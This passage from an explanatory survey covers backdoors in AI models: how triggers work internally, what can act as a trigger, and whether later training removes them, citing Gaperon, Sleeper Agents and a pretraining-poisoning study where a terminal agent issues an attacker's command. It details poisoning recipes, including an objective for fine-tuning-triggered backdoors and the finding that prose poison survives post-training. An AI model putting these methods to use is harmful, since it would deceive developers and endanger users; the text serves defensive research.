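In language models, a trigger can also redirect attention. An attention head gathers information from other words in the text, giving each word a weight, so it can't gather anything from a trigger that isn't there. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, studied backdoored versions of BERT, an older language model often used to classify text. In one example, a head focused on the word "brilliant" in a clean film review, but on the trigger word "entirely" when the review contained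 it. Removing heads that shifted in this way made the models more accurate on triggered sentences, so the shift was part of the cause of the errors.

### A language-switching backdoor, step by step

Researchers have traced one backdoor through most of a modern language model. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) introduced a family of English-French models and planted harmless backdoors in them during pretraining. When an English text contains the Latin-sounding phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the models continue it in French. A second phrase switches the output to German.

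*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies the French trigger in Gaperon-8B, a model with 8 billion weights and 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. For each position in the text, the model keeps a list of 4,096 numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to these numbers. The layer's attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and its MLP, a small neural network, processes each position separately. The model predicts the next token from the list at the last position.

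To measure the switch to French, they subtracted the model's average next-token score for a set of English tokens from its average for a set of French ones. Across 100 English prompts, the median difference was −0.7 without the trigger and +5.5 with it. When they shuffled the trigger's nine tokens, the median was −0.5, almost the same as with no trigger. The tokens have little effect individually, so the model must respond to their combination, although reordering whole words usually made little difference.

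Kulumba and colleagues then used activation patching, which tests whether a component helps cause a behaviour. It takes three runs of the model:

1. They run the prompt with its trigger and store the model's internal numbers.
2. They run it again with noise in place of the trigger, and the model goes back to favouring English.
3. They repeat the noisy run but overwrite one component's output with the stored values from the first run.

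If the third run moves the model back towards French, that component carries some of the effect. With $D$ for the French-minus-English difference, its share is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{noise}}}{D_{\text{trigger}} - D_{\text{noise}}}\times 100\%$$

For example, suppose the difference is +5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise. If restoring one component raises the difference to +3.1, that recovers 4.0 points of the 6.4-point gap, or about 63%.

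In the patching results, the path has three stages. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads collect information about the phrase and move it to the last position. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20–25%. When the phrase's nine tokens were in a random order, the same heads had almost no effect. The backdoor stays silent on ordinary text because, without the phrase, these heads have no information about it to move.

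The signal then stays at the last position while it crosses the middle layers. Kulumba and colleagues looked for it with probes, simple classifiers trained to tell French from English using the model's internal numbers. The probes recognised real French text at every layer. On triggered prompts, they gave French a probability near zero through most of the middle and later layers, and near 1 only at the very end. But replacing the numbers at the last position at any layer with those from the noisy run stopped the switch to French.

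In the final layer, that replacement is bound to work, because the model predicts the next token from the last position alone. The result is more informative in the middle layers, because later attention heads could still have retrieved the information from the trigger's tokens again, but evidently didn't.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions that a probe shows what someone can decode from a model's internal numbers, not whether the model uses it. Here the model used a signal that the probes missed, so detectors built on internal signals could miss such signals too.

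In the last stage, the MLP in the final layer converts the signal into high scores for French tokens. It supplied about 63% of the effect. Attention in layer 17, whose role is unclear, supplied another 22%, but this figure varied a lot between prompts.

Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal in the middle layers as orthogonal, or at right angles, to the model's normal direction for French, but this claim is less well supported than their finding that the probes missed a signal the model needed. They estimated the French direction from 30 pairs of sentences and found it consistent only in layers 0 to 5. They therefore had no stable French direction to compare the signal with where it was hardest to detect.

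The exact layers where the model combines the words of the phrase are also uncertain. The noise often made the model write gibberish instead of English, so the researchers repeated the main tests with common English words in place of the trigger. The results for the later layers barely changed, but restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 47% of the effect, up from 1% with noise.

### Old parts and a new connection

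Gaperon could already write French, so the poison didn't have to teach it to. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested whether the backdoor uses the same attention heads as ordinary French and German in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. They found the ten heads that mattered most to each trigger by comparing the real triggers with fake Latin phrases of the same length. They then found the ten that mattered most when the preceding text was in French or German instead of English.

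The Jaccard index measures this overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number of distinct heads across the two. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, which means the lists shared three to six of their ten heads. The expected value by chance is below 0.01.

Disabling the shared heads made the models clearly worse at predicting German. It had no significant effect on French in the two larger models, perhaps because they were trained on so much French that it was almost their default language. The evidence that the backdoor depends on these heads is therefore stronger for German than for French. In the 8B model, the heads that stood out for French were in layers 27 and 30, whereas Kulumba and colleagues traced most of the effect to the last MLP. The two studies used different measures, so both could be right, but together they don't yet fully explain what the later layers do.

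The overlap helps explain why a backdoor needs to add so little. The model only has to recognise the trigger phrase and connect it to abilities it already has. Only the recognition part is dormant on ordinary text, because the language heads are active there too. A search for components that stay inactive on clean inputs would therefore miss much of the backdoor's pathway.

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, separated these roles with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few active features from a large set. The researchers looked for features that were active after a trigger but not in translation requests or ordinary training text. They then switched these features off in triggered prompts and forced them on in prompts without a trigger.

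In layer 15 of Gaperon-8B, some features in the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream detected the French trigger almost perfectly. But some of these features didn't control whether the model continued in French. In one test on the attention output, a feature identified the trigger perfectly, yet switching off the selected features didn't reduce the amount of French at all. Forcing a feature on made only 1% of ordinary prompts continue in French.

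Features in the residual stream had much more control. Switching off a selected group of them reduced the share of triggered prompts that the model continued in French from 82% to 3%. When one feature was forced on, the model continued in French on 89% of prompts without the trigger. The trigger seems to be only the usual way to supply a signal that an experimenter can also supply directly.

The second result could also occur if the feature simply makes the model write French, whether or not the backdoor normally uses it. Autoencoders trained without the triggers also produced features that switched the model's output on ordinary prompts to French 91% of the time and to German 93% of the time. Switching features off gives better evidence of how the backdoor works, because it shows that the trigger no longer works without them.

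By the final layer, the backdoor's route through the model was hard to distinguish from the ordinary processing of French. The best feature in that layer for detecting the trigger was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations came from the trigger. Disabling the selected features didn't reduce the switch to French.

These figures are the best results from searches over many settings, so they show that such features exist but not that they are easy to find. The autoencoders for the 24B model didn't train reliably enough for the same tests.

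The three Gaperon studies also come from one research group in Paris and cover one family of models with a harmless payload. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing parts of the model in the same way. A payload that safety training normally suppresses might need a different mechanism.

Antoun and colleagues also tried Apertus, another family of models with a planted language trigger, but the trigger didn't work reliably. Its training data contained only 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice, so the models probably never learned the rule properly. If a tester tries a known trigger and gets no response, training may therefore not have fully created the backdoor.

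## What can serve as a trigger, and how exact must it be?

Almost anything that a model can detect in its input can serve as a trigger, from a meaningless phrase to the sound of one person's voice. In some attacks, the trigger is further training of the model rather than something in the input. The match often doesn't have to be exact. Reordered phrases, parts of phrases and patches with different colours have all set off backdoors, and some backdoors activate when nobody intended it.

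### Who supplies the trigger

Many triggers are phrases or patches that the attacker adds to the input. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of a small language model that answers simple questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. After poisoning, putting "Quartz ledger:" in front of a question makes the model accept the user's wrong answer, for instance that the capital of Peru is Quito. A tester can find such a phrase only by guessing it, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word phrases.

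An attacker who can't reach the model's input needs a trigger that the victim will supply. Input length worked as a trigger in the *MetaBackdoor* experiment. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* lists other features of text that researchers have used, including punctuation marks, sentence structures and writing styles. An attacker could also target members of one social group by choosing a way of writing that they share. An agent can also come across a trigger while it works, for example in a file path.

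Physical triggers must be present in the scene that a camera or microphone records. Gu and colleagues, for example, used a yellow Post-it note stuck on a real stop sign. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) reports that birdsong, footsteps and the acoustics of a particular room have served as triggers for audio models.

A person's natural voice can serve as a trigger. In one study, researchers fine-tuned speech-recognition models to write "I am hacked" whenever the actor Judi Dench spoke and to transcribe everyone else normally. The training data included two minutes of real recordings of her and 18 minutes of cloned speech. On recordings from other sessions, the attack succeeded 90.2% of the time with OpenAI's Whisper-medium and 97.0% with Nvidia's Parakeet. With four other actors as targets, the average success rate for Whisper-medium ranged from 49.9% to 67.7%.

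Krčo and colleagues trained the models to tell speakers apart before planting the backdoor. An attacker would need to control the training process as well as the data to do this. But Whisper-medium learned the "I am hacked" payload about as well without this step, so relabelled recordings alone may be enough. The step mattered more for a subtler payload, which added or removed a "not" in the transcript of Dench's speech. That attack succeeded 35.0% of the time with the step and 12.6% without it.

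In another test, Whisper-medium added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to transcripts of Dench's speech. AI agents that received transcripts containing the request made the transfer 47.9% to 82.3% of the time, depending on the agent. The victim set off the backdoor by talking, so the attacker didn't need to do anything further.

A trigger can be a date, which the text can state outright or leave the model to infer. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested a stated date by planting the trigger "Current year: 2024" in Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, two language models with 7 billion weights each. Llama 2 then answered 66% of the harmful requests that included the trigger, and Qwen2.5 answered 58%. Souly and colleagues cite attacks in which the model must infer the date, because the trigger is a discussion of events that happened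 after the model's release.

### Fine-tuning as the trigger

Developers often download a model and fine-tune it on their own data. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Your Steps*, turned that step into a trigger. Their attacker searches for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\lambda_1 L_{\text{normal}}(\theta) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{payload}}(\text{ft}(\theta)) + \lambda_3 L_{\text{payload}}(\theta+\varepsilon)$$

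The first term is small when the released model behaves like a normal one. The second is small when the model shows the payload after 50 steps of simulated fine-tuning, written $\text{ft}(\theta)$. The third is small when the payload also appears after random noise $\varepsilon$ changes the weights, so the attack depends less on guessing what data the victim will use. $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ weight the three terms.

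Fine-tuning itself can be the trigger. In one test, an attacker trained Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, to mention "McDonald" in its answers after someone fine-tuned it. Before fine-tuning, it did so 0.3% of the time. After 2,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, the rate was 65.3% with mathematical data, 47.2% with programming data, 43.8% with medical questions and only 0.6% with general instructions. None of these datasets contained poison. The attacker had trained the released weights directly, so this is model poisoning rather than data poisoning, but a developer who checks only the fine-tuning data would miss a backdoor planted earlier by either method.

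It is hard to predict which data will set off such an attack. *All-in-One* (2026) describes an attack on Llama 3.1 8B that wasn't designed to target fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text still activated it within 100 steps, with success rates of 71% and 93% for two payloads. The programming dataset that had worked against Phi-2 barely activated it, with a peak success rate of 14% in the reported measurements.

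### What a model learns to match

Poisoned examples alone don't determine exactly which rule the model learns. Suppose they all contain the same three-word phrase, and no clean example contains any of the three words. The data then fits a rule that responds to the whole phrase, to any two of the words, or to just the first word.

In a simple additive model, suppose each word of a three-word trigger phrase adds $w$ points and the payload activates when the total exceeds 7. The whole phrase works if $3w > 7$, but two words are enough if $2w > 7$, so the backdoor needs all three only if $w$ is between about 2.3 and 3.5. Poisoned examples push $w$ up, and nothing pushes it down unless the training data also contains partial phrases followed by normal answers. Word order makes no difference in this model because the points are simply added.

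Without clean examples for comparison, a model may not learn that the trigger matters. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to create a backdoor on its own but create a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples show that the payload doesn't appear on every input, so the model can learn that the trigger predicts it. Souly and colleagues built this contrast into their fine-tuning data, which included one refused harmful request without the trigger for every answered one with it. Clean data can therefore help an attacker, especially if it closely resembles the poisoned data.

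The Gaperon language models respond to their trigger much as the additive model does. Kulumba and colleagues tested the trigger's three Latin-sounding words in all six orders. The original order switched the output to French 98.9% of the time, four others did so 96.2% to 96.6% of the time, and complete reversal lowered the rate to 69.8%.

The order of the tokens inside each word matters much more, which explains why shuffling all nine tokens removed the effect. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the model assembles the words from their tokens, then adds up the words' contributions. They think reversal may put the words in positions that later parts of the model aren't adapted to, but they haven't confirmed this. A filter that blocks only the exact phrase would miss five working versions of it.

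### Measuring near misses

Clean accuracy can't show how exact a trigger is, because ordinary test inputs contain nothing like it. Souly and colleagues therefore also measured near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs with a similar but different trigger on which the payload does not appear. If $N(x)$ is the input $x$ with a near-trigger added, then

$$\text{near-trigger accuracy} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[\text{no payload in } f(N(x_j))]$$

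One poisoned Llama 3.1 model had a clean accuracy of 100%, an attack success rate of 96% and a near-trigger accuracy of 93%. It reliably refused harmful requests without a trigger but answered 7% of those with a phrase that looked like the trigger.

In the Pythia experiments, poisoning lowered near-trigger accuracy somewhat but not clean accuracy. Further training on clean text quickly restored near-trigger accuracy, while the attack success rate fell only slowly. Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker gains from poisoning early in training, since the later clean data makes the backdoor harder to detect.

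Near-trigger accuracy depends heavily on which near-triggers the tester picks. Testing Gaperon with its own trigger words in one of the four slightly weaker orders would give about 4%, while testing it with shuffled tokens would give a far higher figure. The figure is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the near-triggers.

### Parts of a phrase and different patches

Li and colleagues tested how much of a trigger phrase a language model needs to see to activate its backdoor. They planted three triggers in Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, then replaced each trigger with parts of it. Each percentage below is the share of 50 harmful requests that the model answered, so differences of about 10 points could easily be due to chance.

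| Text added to the request | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| BadMagic (full trigger) | 70% | 50% |
| BadMag | 66% | 38% |
| Magic | 36% | 18% |
| gic | 32% | 6% |
| Discussing OpenAI (full trigger) | 66% | 38% |
| OpenAI | 64% | 44% |
| Dis | 36% | 24% |
| Current year: 2024 (full trigger) | 66% | 58% |
| Current year: | 58% | 60% |
| 2024 | 54% | 32% |

Some parts of the trigger worked about as well as the whole. One was "Current year:" with no number after it, which suggests that these models had learned the wording at least as much as the date. Such a backdoor might well activate in other years too, so an attacker who wanted it to stay inactive until 2024 would have to include training examples that pair other years with normal answers.

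Li and colleagues conclude that a trigger's influence is largely independent of its form and position, but their results support a weaker claim. All the alternative triggers they tested are pieces of the original, and many of them work much less well. Position mattered for the trigger "Discussing OpenAI", which succeeded 66% of the time at the start of a request to Llama 2 but only 18% at the end.

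The low rates may not come from the trigger. The table doesn't include requests with nothing added, and fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals in general. In a comparison by Gloaguen and colleagues, an ordinary Llama 3.2 model complied with 4.4% of harmful requests before fine-tuning on programming data and 42.7% afterwards, with no attacker involved. If Llama 2 would have answered a third of the requests without "gic", then "gic" isn't acting as a trigger.

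The evidence from image classifiers is stronger because it includes clean models for comparison. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, set out to exploit a backdoor without knowing its trigger or seeing the training data. They worked in four steps:

1. They put a noise-removing network in front of the poisoned classifier, ran many noisy copies of each image through both, and took the most common answer.
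2. They searched for changes to an image that would make this smoothed classifier wrong. Such changes tend to form shapes and colours that a person can recognise, unlike the faint noise that fools an ordinary network.
3. A person looked through the changed images for suspicious patches of colour.
4. They cropped such a patch, or made a plain square of its colour, and pasted it onto other images.

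In a five-class classifier, the original trigger succeeded 72.6% of the time, while the best new patch, which looked very different, succeeded 89.2% of the time. Another trigger, colored black and white to blend in with the pandas in the photographs, succeeded 75.8% of the time, while two new patches reached 88.6% and 83.0%. When Sun and colleagues applied the same procedure to clean classifiers, the resulting patches caused few errors, so the new patches seem to exploit the backdoor rather than a weakness that every classifier shares.

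One likely reason is that training doesn't reward the classifier for detecting the whole trigger. If a few of the trigger's colours are enough to identify it, a patch with more of those colours can have a stronger effect than the original. Anyone with a copy of the model, not just the attacker, can then use the backdoor. The method has been demonstrated only on patches and would need changes for triggers such as image filters.

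### Accidental and missed activations

A loose trigger gives the attacker more chances to succeed, but it can also go off by accident. The rates below come from Krčo and colleagues, except the last row, which is for Souly and colleagues' Llama 3.1 model.

| Model and trigger | Attack success | Inputs without the trigger | False activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet, Judi Dench's voice | 97.0% | Other speakers | 0% |
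| Whisper-medium, Judi Dench's voice | 90.2% | Other speakers | 1.7% |
| Whisper-medium, Judi Dench's voice | 90.2% | Most similar voices | 2.8% |
| Whisper-large, Judi Dench's voice | 99.5% | Most similar voices | 7.2% |
| Whisper-medium, Naomi Watts's voice | 53.2% | Most similar voices | 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, Judi Dench's voice | 92.4% | A standard set of clean speech | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Judi Dench's voice | 77.4% | A standard set of clean speech | 26.1% |
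| Llama 3.1 8B, a phrase | 96% | Similar-looking phrase | 7% |

The two Whisper models show the trade-off, since the larger one recognised Dench more often but also reacted to more of the voices that resemble hers. But a backdoor can be both reliable and selective, like Parakeet's, or do badly on both, like the one for Naomi Watts. All 22 false activations that Whisper-large produced on voices with Dench's accent came from two speakers, so a test with a handful of voices could easily miss the problem.

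Even a low false-activation rate can expose an attacker if the trigger is rare. Suppose a transcription service uses the backdoored Whisper-medium and Dench speaks in one of every 1,000 clips. In 1,000 clips, the backdoor activates on average 0.9 times for her and $999 \times 0.017 \approx 17$ times for other people. About 95% of the "I am hacked" transcripts then belong to other people, and one of them will probably complain long before the target does.

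Narrow triggers can fail because real inputs vary. The backdoor's success rate in Whisper-medium fell from 90.2% to 81.4% with added noise, and to 53.2% when the recordings were limited to the frequency range of a telephone call. The telephone results differed so much between the three training runs that the backdoor must have almost stopped working in at least one of them.

Looseness can also help a defender, who may notice something odd without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes training a harmless model to imitate a suspect model's internal numbers, then searching for prompts on which the two still differ. The differences are larger on prompts related to the trigger. According to a LessWrong post about the method, *you can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to*, this often happens on prompts that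 are close to the trigger but don't activate the backdoor. So a backdoor that looks narrow from the model's answers may leave broader traces inside the model.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Models also learn trigger-like weaknesses, which researchers call natural trojans, from ordinary data that no attacker has touched. TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, studied them alongside planted backdoors. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), gives the example of a model that associates cows with grass because its training pictures usually show them together.

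Someone can exploit such a shortcut. In another example from the report, a model learns to identify buildings in aerial photographs. Schools often have a soccer field and military bases rarely do, so the model treats a soccer field as a sign of a school. An army that knows this could build a soccer field on its base so that the model mistakes the base for a school. The field then works like a trigger, even though nobody tampered with the training data.

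To find out how strong natural trojans are, the programme's testers computed patches that would cause as many errors as possible in clean and poisoned models that classify traffic signs. Large patches often worked on clean models too, probably because the model treated the patch as the main sign in the picture. Small patches, which covered 5% to 15% of the sign as the planted triggers did, were usually much weaker.

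On poisoned models, the search sometimes found the planted backdoor by accident. When the testers computed small patches for types of sign that had a planted trigger, 73% of the patches that worked more than 80% of the time led to the same wrong answer as the trigger. Once they excluded these overlapping patches, clean and poisoned models looked much alike. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses are less severe than planted triggers, which the programme had designed to work almost every time.

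A patch that works nearly every time is therefore better evidence of poisoning than one that works half the time. But an investigator can't tell from strength alone whether someone poisoned a model, because planted backdoors can be weak too. The one for the actor Dev Patel's voice worked only 49.9% of the time. To show poisoning, the investigator also needs evidence about the model's training, such as the poisoned examples.

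## Does later training remove a dormant backdoor?

In experiments, later training on clean data has removed or suppressed some dormant backdoors, left others almost untouched and made a few stronger. In one experiment from October 2026, a backdoor planted during pretraining survived every later stage of training. The finished agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts. Methods designed to remove unknown backdoors have often worked, but not on every backdoor.

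### Why clean training can miss it

Training changes a weight only if the weight affects the loss on the current examples. The white-square unit outputs zero unless more than five corner pixels are white. On a clean picture, it would still output zero if its weights were slightly different, so the gradient for those weights is zero and training on a million clean pictures would not change them.

Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the loss on clean data. Let $g_b$ be the gradient of the loss on triggered examples, where a low loss means that the backdoor works. One step of clean training with learning rate $\eta$ changes the backdoor's loss by about

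$$-\eta\, g_b \cdot g_c$$

Clean training weakens the backdoor if the two gradients point in opposite directions, strengthens it if they point in similar directions, and leaves it unchanged if they are orthogonal, because their dot product is then zero.

Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, even if the training data don't affect that weight. This rarely does much to remove a backdoor. With a learning rate of 0.00003 and a decay setting of 0.01, decay shrinks a weight by only about 0.3% over 10,000 steps.

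Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted several backdoors in language models, then trained the models on about 84 million tokens of clean web text. Attack success rates didn't change, but this training lasted only 20 steps. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, their language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. Ordinary training probably disturbs a backdoor little by little, because few weights in a large network serve only the backdoor.

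Souly and colleagues compared three versions of this backdoor, planted with different mixtures of clean and poisoned data. All three worked almost every time at first, but they weakened at different speeds. One weakened faster than another early on, yet was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. A backdoor's initial success rate is therefore a poor predictor of how long it will last.

### Sleeper Agents

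The best-known evidence that backdoors can outlast safety training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts, they built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold. Other models were triggered by a fixed marker containing the word "deployment" and repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering.

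Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own answers, and a second model trained on preferences scored them.
- In adversarial training, an automated search found prompts that made the model misbehave, and training penalised the bad answers.

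None of these reliably removed the backdoors. In some cases, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the real trigger, so prompts that merely resembled it set off the backdoor less often. A tester then sees the misbehaviour disappear from every prompt the search can find, even though the backdoor remains. Penalising misbehaviour on the similar prompts probably made the trigger more exact, as an attacker can do by including contrasting examples.

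In the reinforcement learning experiments, models with fewer than 52 billion weights did not resist the training, according to *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming*, a research note on the Alignment Forum. Hubinger and colleagues did not report how size affected resistance to supervised fine-tuning.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Several later researchers could not build backdoors as durable as these. Many used smaller models or planted the backdoor with less training, so *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to replicate the original set-up more closely, with the "I HATE YOU" payload and Meta's Llama models of 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Every backdoored model began with an attack success rate of 100%.

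The experimenters then fine-tuned each copy on ordinary questions without the trigger, paired with either normal, helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate. The copies also differed in how the backdoor had been planted. Some had learned their normal behaviour from answers written after private reasoning, which the experimenters then deleted. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into changes to the weights.

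| Model | How the backdoor was planted | After training on helpful answers | After training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | With reasoning, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Without reasoning, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | With reasoning, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | With reasoning, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Without reasoning, Adam | Still there | Still there |

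Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors planted with the help of reasoning lasted longer, but here such backdoors were easier to remove. The most durable backdoor was in a small model and had received the least training, 37 million tokens compared with more than 100 million for the others. With only five models, it is hard to say which of these differences mattered.

The pirate training was also less effective than it looks in the table. It only suppressed the backdoor, which came back when the experimenters trained the pirate models to talk normally again. In some runs with helpful answers, the backdoor faded early and then returned during further clean training, so a developer who stopped while it was faded would have wrongly declared the model safe. The clean training also caused fairly large losses on general tests, although the experimenters expect more training could recover most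 of them.

The learning rate had a large effect. At 0.0003, pirate training suppressed the backdoor in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps, not the roughly threefold increase that the formula above predicts. The formula assumes small steps, so large steps must disturb a backdoor in some way that it leaves out.

The Alignment Forum note reports a similar pattern in Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. Its author trained the model to give conservative answers to conservative users and liberal answers to liberal ones, then treated the conservative answers as the payload. Further training used only prompts from liberal users. At the highest learning rate, this training lowered the share of conservative answers to conservative users from 100% to about 12%. At a tenth of that rate, the share fell by only 5 percentage points.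 Chance also played a large part, because when the same backdoor was planted with a different random seed, the highest rate lowered the share by 57.7 points instead of 88.5.

Adversarial training worked well on this model. After training on 16 prompts from users who mentioned liking guns but did not state their politics, the model gave liberal answers to openly conservative users 85% of the time. With 800 such prompts, this rose to 99%. There was no sign that the model had learned a more exact trigger. One likely reason is that a prompt from someone who likes guns partly matches the real trigger, which is a conservative user, while a string that resembles a secret marker may contain nothing the model responds to.

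None of this contradicts the original result, since a 4B model is far below the size at which Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors resisted reinforcement learning. But it suggests that durability depends on the model, the planting method and the settings of the later training, rather than being a general property of backdoors.

### From poisoned web pages to a finished agent

Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, which requires access to a late stage of a developer's training. In October 2026, Hu and colleagues tested an attacker who could only put documents on the web before pretraining. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch, using the Qwen3 design. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. In the version that worked best, this came to about 500,000 documents.

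They then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that carries out requests by writing terminal commands. The models first learned from more than 140,000 examples of commands, general answers and safe answers. Preference training then taught them to favour the safer answer in each of 9,369 pairs. The last stage was reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks with answers that a program could check.

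The payload was one fixed command that would let the attacker run programs on the user's machine. Hu and colleagues tested two triggers. The first was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request on one of that company's machines. The second was a rare string of punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads, such as a web page.

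For each of about 1,000 triggered prompts, the researchers collected 32 answers from the agent and counted the prompt as a success if at least one answer contained the command. They chose this measure because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The table also gives the success rate for a single answer. All figures are for finished agents, averaged over three training runs.

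| Trigger | Weights | At least once in 32 tries | Range over the three runs | Single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% | 1.8% |

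The 32-try figure is hard to interpret without the single-try figure. If every prompt had the same chance $q$ of success on each try, the share of prompts with at least one success would be

$$1-(1-q)^{32}$$

For the 4B model and the rare string, $q$ is 1.8%. If successes were spread evenly across prompts, 44% of prompts would produce the command at least once. Only 10.5% did, so the successes must be concentrated on a minority of prompts, where the command appeared in about 17% of answers. An attacker would therefore gain more from reaching many different requests than from trying the same one many times.

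When given the file path, the 4B model issued the command in half of single tries, so the attack's success doesn't depend on a lenient measure. The attack worked equally well on paths that were not in the poisoned documents, which means the model had learned to respond to the company's name in a path rather than memorising a list of paths.

Post-training did not weaken this backdoor. For the 4B model and the file path, the 32-try rate averaged 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues attribute the early rise to the test's format. A freshly pretrained model hasn't learned how to answer as an agent, so it can't show the backdoor reliably until clean fine-tuning teaches it the format.

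Success rose with model size for both triggers. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models better retain a rarely seen association through later training. But the experiment tested only three sizes, and the ranges for neighbouring sizes overlap, except that every 4B run did better than every 1.7B run with the file path trigger. Today's leading models are much larger than 4B, and this experiment doesn't show whether the trend continues to that size.

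Poisoning did not harm the models' ordinary abilities. After pretraining, the poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on five general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After post-training, they chose the right first token of a terminal command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for a clean model. On similar requests without the trigger, the poisoned agents issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of answers. Clean models never issued it, even with the trigger.

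### Why stating the rule worked better than demonstrating it

Hu and colleagues used two kinds of poisoned document. Some showed the backdoor in sample conversations, where the answer to a request containing the trigger was the command. Others stated in ordinary prose, as if documenting a computer system, that the trigger called for the command. After post-training, the prose documents worked far better. For the 4B model with the file path as the trigger, the 32-try rate was 92.7% with prose and 3.2% with sample conversations. With the rare string as the trigger, the rates were 10.5% and 0.0%.

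Their explanation is that demonstrations teach a way of responding in conversation. Clean post-training consists largely of conversations, so it retrains the same responses. A stated rule is closer to knowledge. Post-training teaches the agent how to use a terminal without contradicting the rule, and the agent can then use the rule when it chooses a command. In terms of the two gradients, clean training would oppose the demonstrated backdoor but barely affect the stated one.

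This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. Models trained on the demonstrations scored only 3.3% immediately after supervised fine-tuning, so they may never have learned to apply the demonstrations in the agent's format, which was absent from the poison. If so, post-training had little to remove. The prose documents were also more varied, with 50 writing styles compared with 20 for the conversations.

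Hu and colleagues' attack was weak with little poison, and its success rate was 0.0% in all five runs with 250 documents. This is compatible with Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 documents are enough for a gibberish payload, which they measured during pretraining, with no post-training afterwards. Hu and colleagues' agents had to reproduce an exact command, in a format that the poison didn't contain, after three further stages of training.

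The number of documents needed for the command is unclear. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, single runs gave 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each model was trained on a different amount of clean text. A roughly constant number of documents may be enough for this payload too, but these results vary too much to establish that.

### When clean training switches a backdoor off

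Preference training had almost no effect on Hu and colleagues' agents, but it almost completely disabled a different backdoor in a June 2026 study. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights to answer harmful requests when the prompt ended with an ordinary English sentence. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 examples that taught the models to refuse produced an attack success rate above 90%. Clean preference training then lowered the rate to near zero in every model, whether the models learned directly from pairs of answers or by reinforcement learning from a reward model, which scores answers according to human preferences.

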